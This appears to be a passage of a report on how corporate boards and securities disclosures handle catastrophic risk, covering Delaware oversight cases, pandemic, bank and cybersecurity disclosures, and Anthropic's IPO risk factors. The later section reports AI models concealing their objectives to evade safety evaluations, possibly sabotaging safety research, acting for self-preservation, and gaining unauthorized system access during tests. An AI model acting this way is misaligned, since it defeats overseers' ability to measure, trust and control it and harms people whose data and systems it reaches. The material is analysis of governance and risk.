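In January 2024, soon after the reforms, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair other parts and had neither put them back nor recorded their removal. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed the case in August 2026.

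By then, Boeing's board records looked completely different. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a board that discussed airplane safety at every meeting and a safety committee that met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received reports drawn from a safety risk register. A separate channel was meant to notify directors of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable after that.

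The records link production risks to a scheduling decision. In a December 2022 presentation, managers reported that staffing, quality, suppliers and factory conditions threatened the planned production rate of the 737 MAX. The company's target dates were pushed back by months in the same presentation.

The register also rated "stamping", a risk related to the one that came true, as moderate and listed plans to correct it. Stamping included employees certifying a manufacturing step that had not been done properly. A 2023 compliance report to directors showed that the number of such failures had stayed steady since 2021 and that Boeing's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Having an owner and a plan for this risk did not prevent the repair crew from leaving out the bolts.

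The shareholders argued that dozens of such reports were warnings that the board had ignored. Zurn disagreed, because managers were working on the problems and telling the directors about them. Some of the reports had nothing to do with the door plug. A report counts as a warning only if the problem it describes resembles the disaster that followed and the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. If every report of a problem counted, a board that asked for more reports would face more liability.

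*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, reads the ruling as a limit on the duty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) treats it as a "practical roadmap" for boards: assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, maintain ways to escalate and fix problems, and record what the board does about them. A board that follows this advice will learn more than Blue Bell's did. But the court judged the directors' good faith, not whether their system worked, and a board can meet the legal standard in the years before an accident.

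### Citigroup and the limits of foresight

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their oversight claims. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2009), the court reasoned that the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or misjudging a business risk.

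Under the *Citigroup* decision, directors must watch for misconduct and illegal activity but are not liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks unless they acted in bad faith, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*. Another firm's summary, Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), calls the decision both the "birth announcement" and the "obituary" of a duty to oversee business performance, because the court accepted that the duty might exist but made it almost impossible to enforce.

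Courts have good reason to treat business risk differently from lawbreaking. Suppose 100 boards each take a gamble with a 95 percent chance of a large profit and a 5 percent chance of ruin. About five companies fail, and judges see only those five. A judge can't easily tell from a failure whether the board was foolish or unlucky, but can much more easily tell whether the company broke a law.

Courts' deference to directors' judgment is a problem because it protects boards most when a risk is rare and hard to estimate. Directors who dismissed a 1 percent chance of disaster can nearly always argue that they made a judgment about the future. In her 2026 opinion, Zurn quotes an earlier ruling in which the judge wrote that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although the judge could imagine an extreme example.

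### Where AI scenarios fall

How well the duty fits an AI scenario depends on whether a law is involved, whether the danger is central to the safety of the company's products, and whether anyone had specific evidence of it. The table's assessments are inferences from the three companies' cases, not rulings.

| Scenario | Fit with the Caremark duty |
|---|---|
| An AI developer's tests show that a model helps people make a pathogen, and the board has no way to hear about such results | Strong, especially if an AI safety law covers the developer |
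| The DNA company's board never asks about the safety of its screening | Fairly strong, because screening is central to the product's safety |
| An AI developer's board studies the evidence, concludes that a new model is safe enough and turns out to be wrong | Weak, unless the release broke a law |
| Clients leave the accounting firm because AI does the work for almost nothing | Very weak, because this is a business risk |
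| Another company's AI escapes human control and ruins a supermarket chain | Almost none |

An AI developer's board can make no effort to learn of a danger, or it can learn of the danger and make a bad decision. The duty of oversight is strictest about the first failure and very lenient about the second if the directors acted in good faith. The threat of a lawsuit might therefore get a catastrophic scenario into the board papers, and even onto the agenda, without changing what the company does.

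For the DNA company, much would depend on whether a safety risk is enough to support an oversight claim when no specific law applies. Strine described food safety at Blue Bell as the company's most central "consumer safety and legal compliance issue", a phrase that covers both safety and law. Under Zurn's 2026 opinion, a warning can count if it shows that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", but Zurn also stressed the difference between legal and business risk. If no rule required the company to screen orders, its directors could argue that how much to spend on screening was a business decision.

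Executives can face oversight claims too. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery declined to dismiss one against a McDonald's executive, according to a Debevoise post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If a senior executive at the DNA company read the analyst's warning and hid it, shareholders might have a better case against that executive than against directors who never saw it.

### Do AI safety laws turn catastrophe into a compliance matter?

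The argument that they do starts from the rule that a board must try to monitor its company's central compliance risks and may not knowingly let the company break the law. Several AI developers now have legal duties concerning catastrophic risk, most clearly under California's SB 53. So a developer's board with no system for monitoring compliance with those duties resembles Blue Bell's. It shouldn't matter that SB 53 is a state law, since Blue Bell's legal obligations also included state food safety rules.

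This is persuasive when a large developer breaks its published safety plan, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their plans. For example, a plan might require the developer to test whether each model can help people make biological weapons. If managers skip the test to meet a release date, and directors learn of it and do nothing, shareholders could argue that the board knowingly let the company break the law.

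The argument is much weaker if the company runs the test and finds that the model gives some help, but less than the limit the company set in its own plan. Releasing the model may be reckless, but it follows the plan, so the directors would probably get the same protection as Citigroup's directors. Courts can review whether the company followed its plan, but they leave much of the underlying risk to the board's judgment.

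A board that receives SB 53's quarterly reports of employees' concerns has at least one reporting channel, so shareholders would struggle to show that it had no oversight system at all. But the reports would also put specific warnings in the company's records. Future suits against developers would therefore probably depend on whether directors ignored a warning, the question on which Boeing's shareholders lost in 2026.

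Voluntary commitments matter less, although a committee set up under the White House Accord would receive auditors' findings that shareholders might later obtain.

Practitioners differ mainly on how much is settled. Akerman, a law firm, argues that the duty to monitor risks central to the company already applies to AI. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that boards need a company-wide view of AI risk and that patchwork oversight at lower levels is not enough, but it notes that AI lacks the baseline of regulation that other subjects have. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) are more cautious. In *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, they consider it an open question how courts will treat AI oversight failures.

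Scholars also disagree about how far the duty should reach. Shiman considers it "oversized". In *Marchand*, Strine acknowledges that some commentators want a stricter duty than courts impose, citing the law professors John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon among others. Armour and Gordon apply the universal-owner argument to banks whose failure could damage the whole economy, and conclude that their directors should face greater liability. The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose model could cause a catastrophe.

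Even a successful suit would deter little. A settlement as large as Boeing's would equal about 0.01 percent of the damage from a $2 trillion catastrophe. None of the money would go to the people harmed, although Zurn acknowledged in the 2021 opinion that the main victims of the crashes were the dead and their families. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider the public interest, but this doesn't give the public a right to sue them.

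### Oversight suits about AI so far

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk, according to Bongiorno and colleagues. Shareholders have, however, sued the directors of at least four large technology companies over AI, and all four suits involve copyright:

- **Adobe.** A shareholder alleges that the board knowingly let the company train its AI tools on copyrighted material, as The D&O Diary (2026) reported in April.
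- **Microsoft.** A suit filed on June 30 makes a similar allegation, according to The D&O Diary (2026).
- **Apple.** Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a claim that directors and executives knew their use of copyrighted works could lead to lawsuits.
- **Alphabet.** A suit filed on November 11 accuses 13 directors and officers of "an unlawful business strategy" of training AI on pirated data and people's voiceprints, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026).

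The shareholders' allegations are unproven, and the courts may dismiss them. Earlier cases left this kind of claim the easiest to bring, because it concerns compliance with copyright law rather than foresight, the alleged harm has already occurred, and shareholders can cite copyright holders' lawsuits as warnings. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the Alphabet complaint refers to a "tidal wave of litigation". Rulings in these cases may do little to settle Delaware law, since Apple is incorporated in California and Microsoft in Washington State.

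None of these suits, as reported, accuses directors of failing to oversee a risk of mass harm or loss of control. California's November suit against OpenAI comes closer, but in that case a state is suing a company, not shareholders suing a board. More shareholders may soon be able to sue, because Anthropic priced its initial public offering in November 2026, according to a headline listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

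### The boards that courts never see

Shareholders who want board papers to investigate wrongdoing must first show a credible reason to suspect it, and a disaster often helps provide one. If directors at another ice cream company had read their listeria results in 2013, closed a plant and prevented an outbreak, shareholders would have had no wrongdoing to investigate and the board's minutes would still be private.

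Good records can keep a case out of court even after a disaster. Ervine (2026) notes in *Duty of Oversight* that shareholders' lawyers may decide not to sue after reading the records of a well-documented process. Published opinions may therefore overrepresent boards with empty minutes, so the cases are better evidence of how information can fail to reach a board than of how often this happens.

Court cases are weak evidence that a safety committee prevents disasters. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 companies have no board safety committee, and that every company has a 1 percent chance of a disaster in ten years. On average, seven companies without a committee and three companies with one will have a disaster. Someone who read only the ten resulting court opinions might conclude that committees prevent disasters, even though they make no difference in this example. If committees halved the risk,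 the expected numbers would be seven and 1.5. With so few cases, chance could easily hide the difference.

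## How boards handled earlier rare disasters

Court records cover only the companies that shareholders sued. The COVID-19 pandemic, the financial crisis that began in 2007 and the spread of cyberattacks each hit many companies, so researchers can compare what those companies wrote or did beforehand with what happened to them.

Before COVID-19, most companies had not mentioned the risk of a pandemic in their annual reports. Some large banks failed to see how much they could lose on mortgages, and at least one raised its own risk limits even though it saw its risks growing. Cybersecurity rules made annual reports longer more reliably than they made them better. An AI catastrophe would be harder to prepare for in one respect, because it would have no precedent, unlike all of these disasters.

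### Pandemic warnings before COVID-19

Pandemics were a familiar danger in 2018. Influenza had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had disrupted business across Asia. The British government had listed pandemic influenza in its National Risk Register since 2008, and the World Health Organization and Bill Gates had warned of a global outbreak. If a company left pandemics out of its annual report, its managers probably knew of the risk but had either decided it was immaterial or never considered what it would mean for their business.

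Finance researchers searched the risk factors in 2,427 Form 10-Ks that US companies filed in 2018. They looked for 18 terms, such as "pandemic", "infectious disease" and "SARS", and excluded health care and drug companies, which use such words in their ordinary business. Only 509 companies, or 21 percent, used any of the terms.

| Industry | Share of companies that used a pandemic-related term |
|---|---|
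| Restaurants, hotels and motels | 75% |
| Food | 68% |
| Candy and soda | 50% |
| Retail | about 30% |
| Oil | less than 6% |
| Textiles, coal, gold, shipbuilding and railroad equipment | 0% |

The industries that warned most often did not lose the most when the pandemic arrived, which suggests that companies had not understood their own exposure. The researchers compared the warnings with share returns between February 3 and March 23, 2020, and found a correlation of 0.137. Good warnings would have made it strongly negative. Food companies had warned often but lost relatively little, while oil companies had rarely warned and their shares fell by nearly 60 percent, partly because of a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia.

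Seven weeks of share prices are a crude measure of harm, and the word search was also imprecise. One of its 18 terms was "health concerns", which a soda company might use when writing about sugar. The share of companies that actually warned of a pandemic may therefore have been below 21 percent.

Many of the warnings also contained little information. CNO Financial Group, an insurer, used the word "pandemic" more than any other company, but its two paragraphs on disasters and pandemics gave no specifics. Morningstar (2020) found that most mentions before the outbreak came in boilerplate lists of possible disasters. Southwest Airlines' list included fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, war and computer viruses, but not disease.

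The four companies that used pandemic-related terms most often all did most of their business in Asia, where SARS had done the most damage. Companies seem to write about disasters they have lived through. Most other companies caught up within weeks of the outbreak. In a survey of quarterly reports filed between March 10 and April 13, 2020, about 88.5 percent of companies included at least one new or updated risk factor (LexBlog, 2020).

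Investors gave companies little reason to warn of a pandemic in advance. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a summary of research at a German business school, reports that shares in companies that had warned in 2019 of the risk of an epidemic fell when one came, but rose on good news about it. These companies may simply have been more exposed than others. But a manager who expects a candid warning to make the share price less stable has a reason to leave it out.

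As with AI, the filings don't show which companies had a plan.

In their risk factors for 2024, 43 percent of US companies mentioned AI, about twice the share that mentioned pandemics in 2018. But most of the AI warnings concern everyday problems. The share of companies that warn of an AI catastrophe is a better comparison with the pandemic figure, and it appears to be far lower.

### What two banks knew before the crisis

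UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down its investments by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About half of that came from securities it had considered almost risk-free. These were AAA-rated slices of bundled American debt, mostly mortgages, that were first in line for repayment. UBS held about $50 billion of them before the crisis. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the bank did not understand how exposed it was to the mortgage market until August 2007.

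The bank's reporting system hid the danger. Its risk models relied heavily on the securities' AAA ratings, so the securities added almost nothing to the measured risk and key internal reports left them out. Reports to senior managers also showed only the exposure that remained after hedges, which are contracts meant to offset losses. These reports omitted any holding that staff considered fully hedged, even when the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. The bank also ran stress tests, but based them on historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

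Some UBS employees had seen parts of the problem. Its mortgage analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect losses on AAA securities. Internal auditors told a risk committee that such securities could lose their protection suddenly. The committee asked for a study of whether the investment bank faced this danger, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

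The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's risk staff had knowingly ignored the danger, and it accepted that nobody could have foreseen how fast the crisis would unfold. It still ruled that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct, because the bank had not adequately assessed or limited the risk.

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, measured its risks better but did not act on the results. Anton Valukas, the lawyer appointed by the court to investigate the failure, told Congress that Lehman's models had accurately shown that it was exceeding its risk limits (*Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, 2010). Lehman had told the SEC that its firm-wide limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". In May 2007 it nevertheless committed to its largest single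 investment, the property company Archstone, knowing that the deal would break the limit. It then raised the limit. Between December 2006 and December 2007, Lehman raised it three times, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion.

Lehman's stress tests also left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial real estate. The tests it shared with the SEC showed possible losses of less than $4 billion. When staff experimentally added the missing assets in 2008, the loss rose to $9.4 billion in one test and $13.4 billion in another. Valukas concluded that the original tests gave "false comfort" and deprived the board of information that might have led to stronger action.

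Lehman's directors heard about risk at every board meeting. Managers told them that the bank was deliberately taking more risk to grow while its competitors pulled back, and that it had exceeded its risk limits. The managers did not tell them what the stress tests left out, or how far and for how long the bank had exceeded some limits. The directors later said they would have liked to know more about such problems if they were serious, but would not necessarily have acted.

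More complete reports could have helped UBS's board, but Lehman needed someone with the power to enforce a limit when doing so became expensive. An AI developer that sets its own limits on dangerous capabilities could face Lehman's problem. If a new model exceeded a limit just as a competitor was about to release a similar model, managers would be tempted to raise the limit and might sincerely believe that the old one had been too strict.

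### Did stronger risk management protect banks?

UBS and Lehman are well known because their losses were so large. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) compared a wider group of 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78 percent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

They gave each bank a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, based mainly on its annual reports and proxy statements. Four parts of the score measured the standing of the chief risk officer:

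- whether the bank had one;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives;
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's.

The other two parts were whether the board committee that oversaw risk had at least one independent director with experience in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average for such committees.

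The researchers then measured tail risk, meaning the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks with stronger risk management had lower tail risk the following year. A typical difference in score (one standard deviation) went with a reduction of 5 to 13 percent, depending on the method. For an average bank, that means a fall of 4.1 to 4.4 percent on a very bad day instead of 4.7 percent. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis.

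Ellul and Yerramilli split the score into the board's part and the chief risk officer's part. The board's part accounted for most of the differences in bad loans, tail risk and share returns during the crisis, which is some of the best evidence that a board committee's expertise and activity matter in a rare disaster. But when they followed the same banks over many years, neither part by itself had a clear link with tail risk.

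It is hard to tell whether strong risk management made the banks safer. A cautious bank might avoid dangerous loans and also appoint a powerful risk officer, without one causing the other. A bank that plans to take large risks might strengthen its controls first, which would make good controls look less useful than they are.

The researchers addressed this problem in two ways. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a lasting culture of caution. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. One bank's decision to promote its risk officer should not directly change another bank's losses several years later. The link with lower tail risk held in both tests. However, banks of similar size may have faced the same pressure from regulators,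 which could have changed their lending directly.

The mechanism is also unclear from the study. Banks with higher scores appeared to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size. A change in attitude toward risk may still explain part of the result.

Banks did not reliably improve with experience. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade and did not strengthen it any faster. In about 69 percent of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

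The study suggests that investors should look in AI companies' proxy statements for the authority of the person in charge of safety, the knowledge of the directors who supervise that person, and how often they meet. The committee's name is less informative. But the study measured harm by the bank's own share price, so a similar study of AI developers would miss much of the harm to outsiders.

### Did cybersecurity rules improve disclosure?

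The SEC has tried three times to improve companies' cybersecurity disclosures, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023). In 2011, its staff issued guidance on how existing disclosure rules applied to cyber risks. In 2018, the commission issued its own guidance, which largely followed the 2011 text, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The 2018 guidance added that companies might need to mention past attacks when describing the risk of future ones.

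In 2023, the SEC adopted a rule that requires companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, according to Mondaq. In a new part of the annual report, Item 1C, companies must also describe how they manage cyber risk and how their board oversees it.

Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that before the SEC's 2011 guidance, whether a company warned of cyber risk was related to whether it later reported an incident. Adams and Moore (2025), reviewing earlier research in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, report that this link weakened after the guidance.

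A likely reason is that almost every company began to include a warning. Audit Analytics, a research firm, found that more than 90 percent of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, listed cyber risk among their risk factors. A warning that nearly every company gives can't help investors identify the most vulnerable ones. The firm also counted 84 breaches at SEC-registered companies in 2017 but found only 29 of that year's breaches in SEC filings. Some of the others may have been too small to be material.

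Adams and Moore also studied 61 US companies that suffered ransomware attacks between 2018 and 2021. They took 7,681 statements about cybersecurity from 314 annual reports and sorted them by subject. The table gives the number of statements in the median report.

| Subject | 2018 | 2023, without Item 1C | 2023, with Item 1C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might go wrong | 9 | 16 | 16.5 |
| How the company reduces the risk | 1 | 1 | 19 |
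| Damage from attacks | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All statements on cybersecurity | 11 | 24 | 44 |

Under the guidance, companies wrote far more about what might go wrong but no more about what they were doing to reduce the risk. They wrote a great deal about their risk management after the 2023 rule required them to describe it. A specific question seems to work better than a general reminder to disclose important risks.

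More statements do not necessarily mean better ones, however. Only 38 of the 61 companies had completed Item 1C, and Adams and Moore left a detailed study of its contents for later. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) examined 3,440 of the new disclosures and found that their quality varied. A quarter of the companies that had suffered a ransomware attack never used the word "ransomware" in any of the annual reports that Adams and Moore collected.

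Companies have also limited what they disclose about incidents. Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024) describes a review of 71 incident reports, 52 percent of which contained only vague boilerplate about what had happened. The reviewer, BreachRx, sells incident-management software, so it had a commercial reason to find fault. Later reports have given more detail about affected systems and data, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025).

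By May 2026, 29 companies had reported a cyber incident under the SEC's mandatory item for material incidents and 50 had used a voluntary item, according to a Debevoise count summarized by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Companies can use the voluntary item to inform investors without admitting that the attack was material. The SEC encouraged this in 2024 by asking companies to reserve the mandatory item for material incidents.

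The legal system may also reward vague disclosures. Accounting researchers have found that courts are less likely to judge risk factors inadequate when they are longer and less specific. The SEC is less likely to question standardized ones. So the threat of lawsuits probably gives companies less reason to be specific than the law's demand for "meaningful" warnings would suggest.

A general reminder from the SEC about AI would probably lead companies to write more about what might go wrong. A rule requiring them to disclose who tests their most dangerous systems, and who can stop their release, would probably produce more useful information. It might not make the systems safer, since none of these studies shows that better disclosure reduced cyberattacks. A deadline for reporting incidents would do nothing to prevent a first catastrophe unless it covered near misses.

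### How far the comparisons hold for AI

Boards had far more evidence about these earlier disasters than they have about an AI catastrophe. Historians had recorded pandemics for centuries, banks had decades of data on loan losses, and companies could study thousands of cyberattacks. If many companies failed to register these dangers despite that evidence, they could easily miss the danger of an AI catastrophe, which has no precedent.

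But data can also mislead a board. UBS had plenty of statistics, but they came from a calmer period and so made its mortgage securities look safe. Directors who know they have no record of AI catastrophes may be more willing to work through how one could happen, for example with a reverse stress test.

AI is also unusual in that some heads of AI developers have publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around one in ten. No chief executive of a leading bank gave comparable odds in 2006 that mortgage securities would wreck the economy. Directors of these AI developers would find it hard to claim that they weren't warned. Directors of other companies may discount the statements as speculation or marketing, and even repeated public warnings from respected sources can have little effect on annual reports, as happened in the years before the pandemic.

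Banks are the closer comparison for AI developers because they created much of the risk themselves and profited from it as it grew. A bank that survived a crisis could change its controls before the next one, even if the banks hit hardest in 1998 did not do so faster than others. An AI developer might not get that chance after a catastrophe that killed millions of people or left humans unable to regain control.

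None of these disasters is a good test for a transformative scenario. Restaurants and hotels suddenly lost their customers in 2020, but people still wanted to eat out and travel, and most of the demand returned. An accounting firm whose clients switch to cheap AI may lose them for good, with no single event to force its board to meet. The decline of photographic film is a closer comparison, because a new technology permanently replaced what companies were selling.

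All of these comparisons also suffer from hindsight bias, because researchers study the disasters that happened. Suppose a company faces 40 equally likely disasters and has room to describe ten of them properly. If one of the 40 occurs, there is a 75 percent chance that the company had not described it, even though its managers did nothing foolish. That is a fair defense for a company struck by something obscure. It is weaker for an airline that left out pandemics, which governments had for years ranked among the gravest risks, and weaker still for an AI developer whose chief executive has warned of catastrophe.

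## What AI developers tell investors about catastrophe

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). It warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in an IPO filing. Annual reports from companies that mainly use AI contain almost nothing similar.

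Anthropic described in some detail how AI could cause a catastrophe, but it usually presented the result as a loss to its own business, and the most widely quoted passages give no probabilities. SpaceX, whose xAI division also trains advanced models, had published its own prospectus in May with AI warnings that appear much more ordinary.

### What Anthropic warned about

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and the one from Meta's IPO at 15,600. But the section from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker, runs to 50,400 words, so length alone isn't a sign of unusual danger. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary problems, such as losing key staff or depending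 on a few large customers.

In one of its extreme warnings, Anthropic wrote that its most capable models already have abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical, biological or other weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In another, it wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" because their goals differ from what people intended, developers specified the goals wrongly, or the systems try to preserve themselves.

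Anthropic also relies on its models to build and check their successors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of future models. The next model might then inherit the problem and help check the one after it.

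Some models have also become better at getting around safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". This may be the filing's most important warning for a board, because directors rely on such measurements to judge whether a model is safe to release.

Suppose one new model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A model that passes has about a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If models learn to hide their objectives and the test catches only half, that chance rises to 5.3 percent. Directors would also see fewer failed tests, which they could mistake for progress.

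Anthropic also disclosed some past incidents. According to Mills, four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed a person's private information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Companies rarely disclose this much about past incidents, as Jaworski and Sutton found in Britain.

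### Who holds the concern

Anthropic's sentence about risks to humanity begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and then adds regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. Anthropic does not say there whether it shares these concerns, so the sentence would be true whether the danger was large or tiny. The company was more direct about other dangers.

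| Subject | Anthropic's wording | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or extinction | "Concerns have been raised" | A report of what people think |
| AI that acts on its own | "There is a risk" | A possibility |
| Ability to measure alignment | "may decline" | A possibility |
| Help with weapons | Its best models "have demonstrated" relevant abilities | A fact about its own models |
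| Safeguards against misuse | They "are incomplete" and "have been" circumvented | A fact about its own controls |

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it believes AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialization or electricity. It therefore presents a transformative scenario largely as a reason to buy the shares. If clients left an accounting firm for cheap AI, the firm's loss would be part of the growth Anthropic describes.

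The sentence about humanity makes the danger conditional on people developing and running advanced AI without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". In a separate passage, Anthropic describes its safeguards as incomplete, which suggests that the condition may already be partly met. Some investors might still find the condition reassuring, since Anthropic is known for its interest in safety and readers have to connect the two passages themselves.

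### Whose loss counts

When Anthropic tells investors about a danger to the public, it usually also explains how that danger could hurt the company. For example, it warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. That could lead to safety incidents, regulation or reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business", Ortutay reports. It also warned that even an accident at another developer could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic.

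Nolan quotes an exception in which Anthropic wrote, without mentioning itself, that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order".

The emphasis on business is normal for a prospectus but striking here because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Harm to outsiders therefore counts against Anthropic's own objectives, which is not true of most companies.

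Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 could already serve part of that purpose. According to a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report sets out three ways that AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Investors would probably learn more about how Anthropic assesses these dangers from that report than from the prospectus.

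The risk of extinction also gives an investor little reason to prefer shares in a supermarket to shares in Anthropic, because extinction would make both worthless. But if someone used Claude to make a pathogen that killed 10,000 people, lawsuits and regulators might ruin Anthropic while the supermarket carried on as before. The risk of such an attack should therefore affect Anthropic's share price more than the risk of extinction does, even though extinction would be far worse. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked in September how the lawyers would handle the subject, calling it "a doozy of a risk factor".

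### The missing probability

In a 2023 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. Nolan reports that range as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimates a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

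Anthropic was valued at $965 billion by June. A 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe wiping out that value would give shareholders an expected loss of about $97 billion to $241 billion. A risk of that size is plainly material under the test in *Basic*.

Amodei has not always sounded so alarmed. In September, the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), reports that the closest he came to an answer was that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". Someone could describe a 10 percent chance that way, but few listeners would guess the number from the phrase. That month, Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, Ortutay reports.

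Lawyers have reasons to leave out a probability of catastrophe. Companies seldom give odds in risk factors, no data exist to support an estimate here, and a plaintiff could later ask how the company calculated it. But Anthropic could have disclosed its chief executive's estimate as his opinion and explained how much its other leaders disagree with him. An investor who reads only the widely quoted warnings would miss that estimate, which he has given on a podcast.

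The filing is somewhat clearer about how Anthropic might respond. The company may delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations or monitoring show that it needs more testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). EconoTimes mentions no test result that would automatically stop a release. The prospectus is a poor place to look for a detailed safety plan because SEC staff often ask companies to remove reassuring language from their risk factors.

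Anthropic warned investors that delaying or withholding models could weaken its competitive position, and The Straits Times reports that the company described the returns on its safety spending as unclear. In a passage Mills quotes, Anthropic also warned that its models could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors learn from these warnings that Anthropic could lose money by moving too slowly or too quickly, but not which risk its directors would choose.

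The same tension affects AI that speeds up its own development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets building such AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Yet Anthropic also warned that AI's contribution to research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Ortutay. An investor who wants the plan to succeed is also, to some extent, betting that this won't happen.

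### A loss too large to insure

Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." According to EconoTimes, the company also doubted whether insurers would have the expertise to cover one.

This claim is plausible. Insurers can cover warehouse fires because one fire rarely causes another and none costs more than a warehouse and its contents. A catastrophic failure of a widely used AI model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, and nobody knows the maximum loss. American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion in capital to absorb unexpected losses. The $2 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example would cost about twice that.

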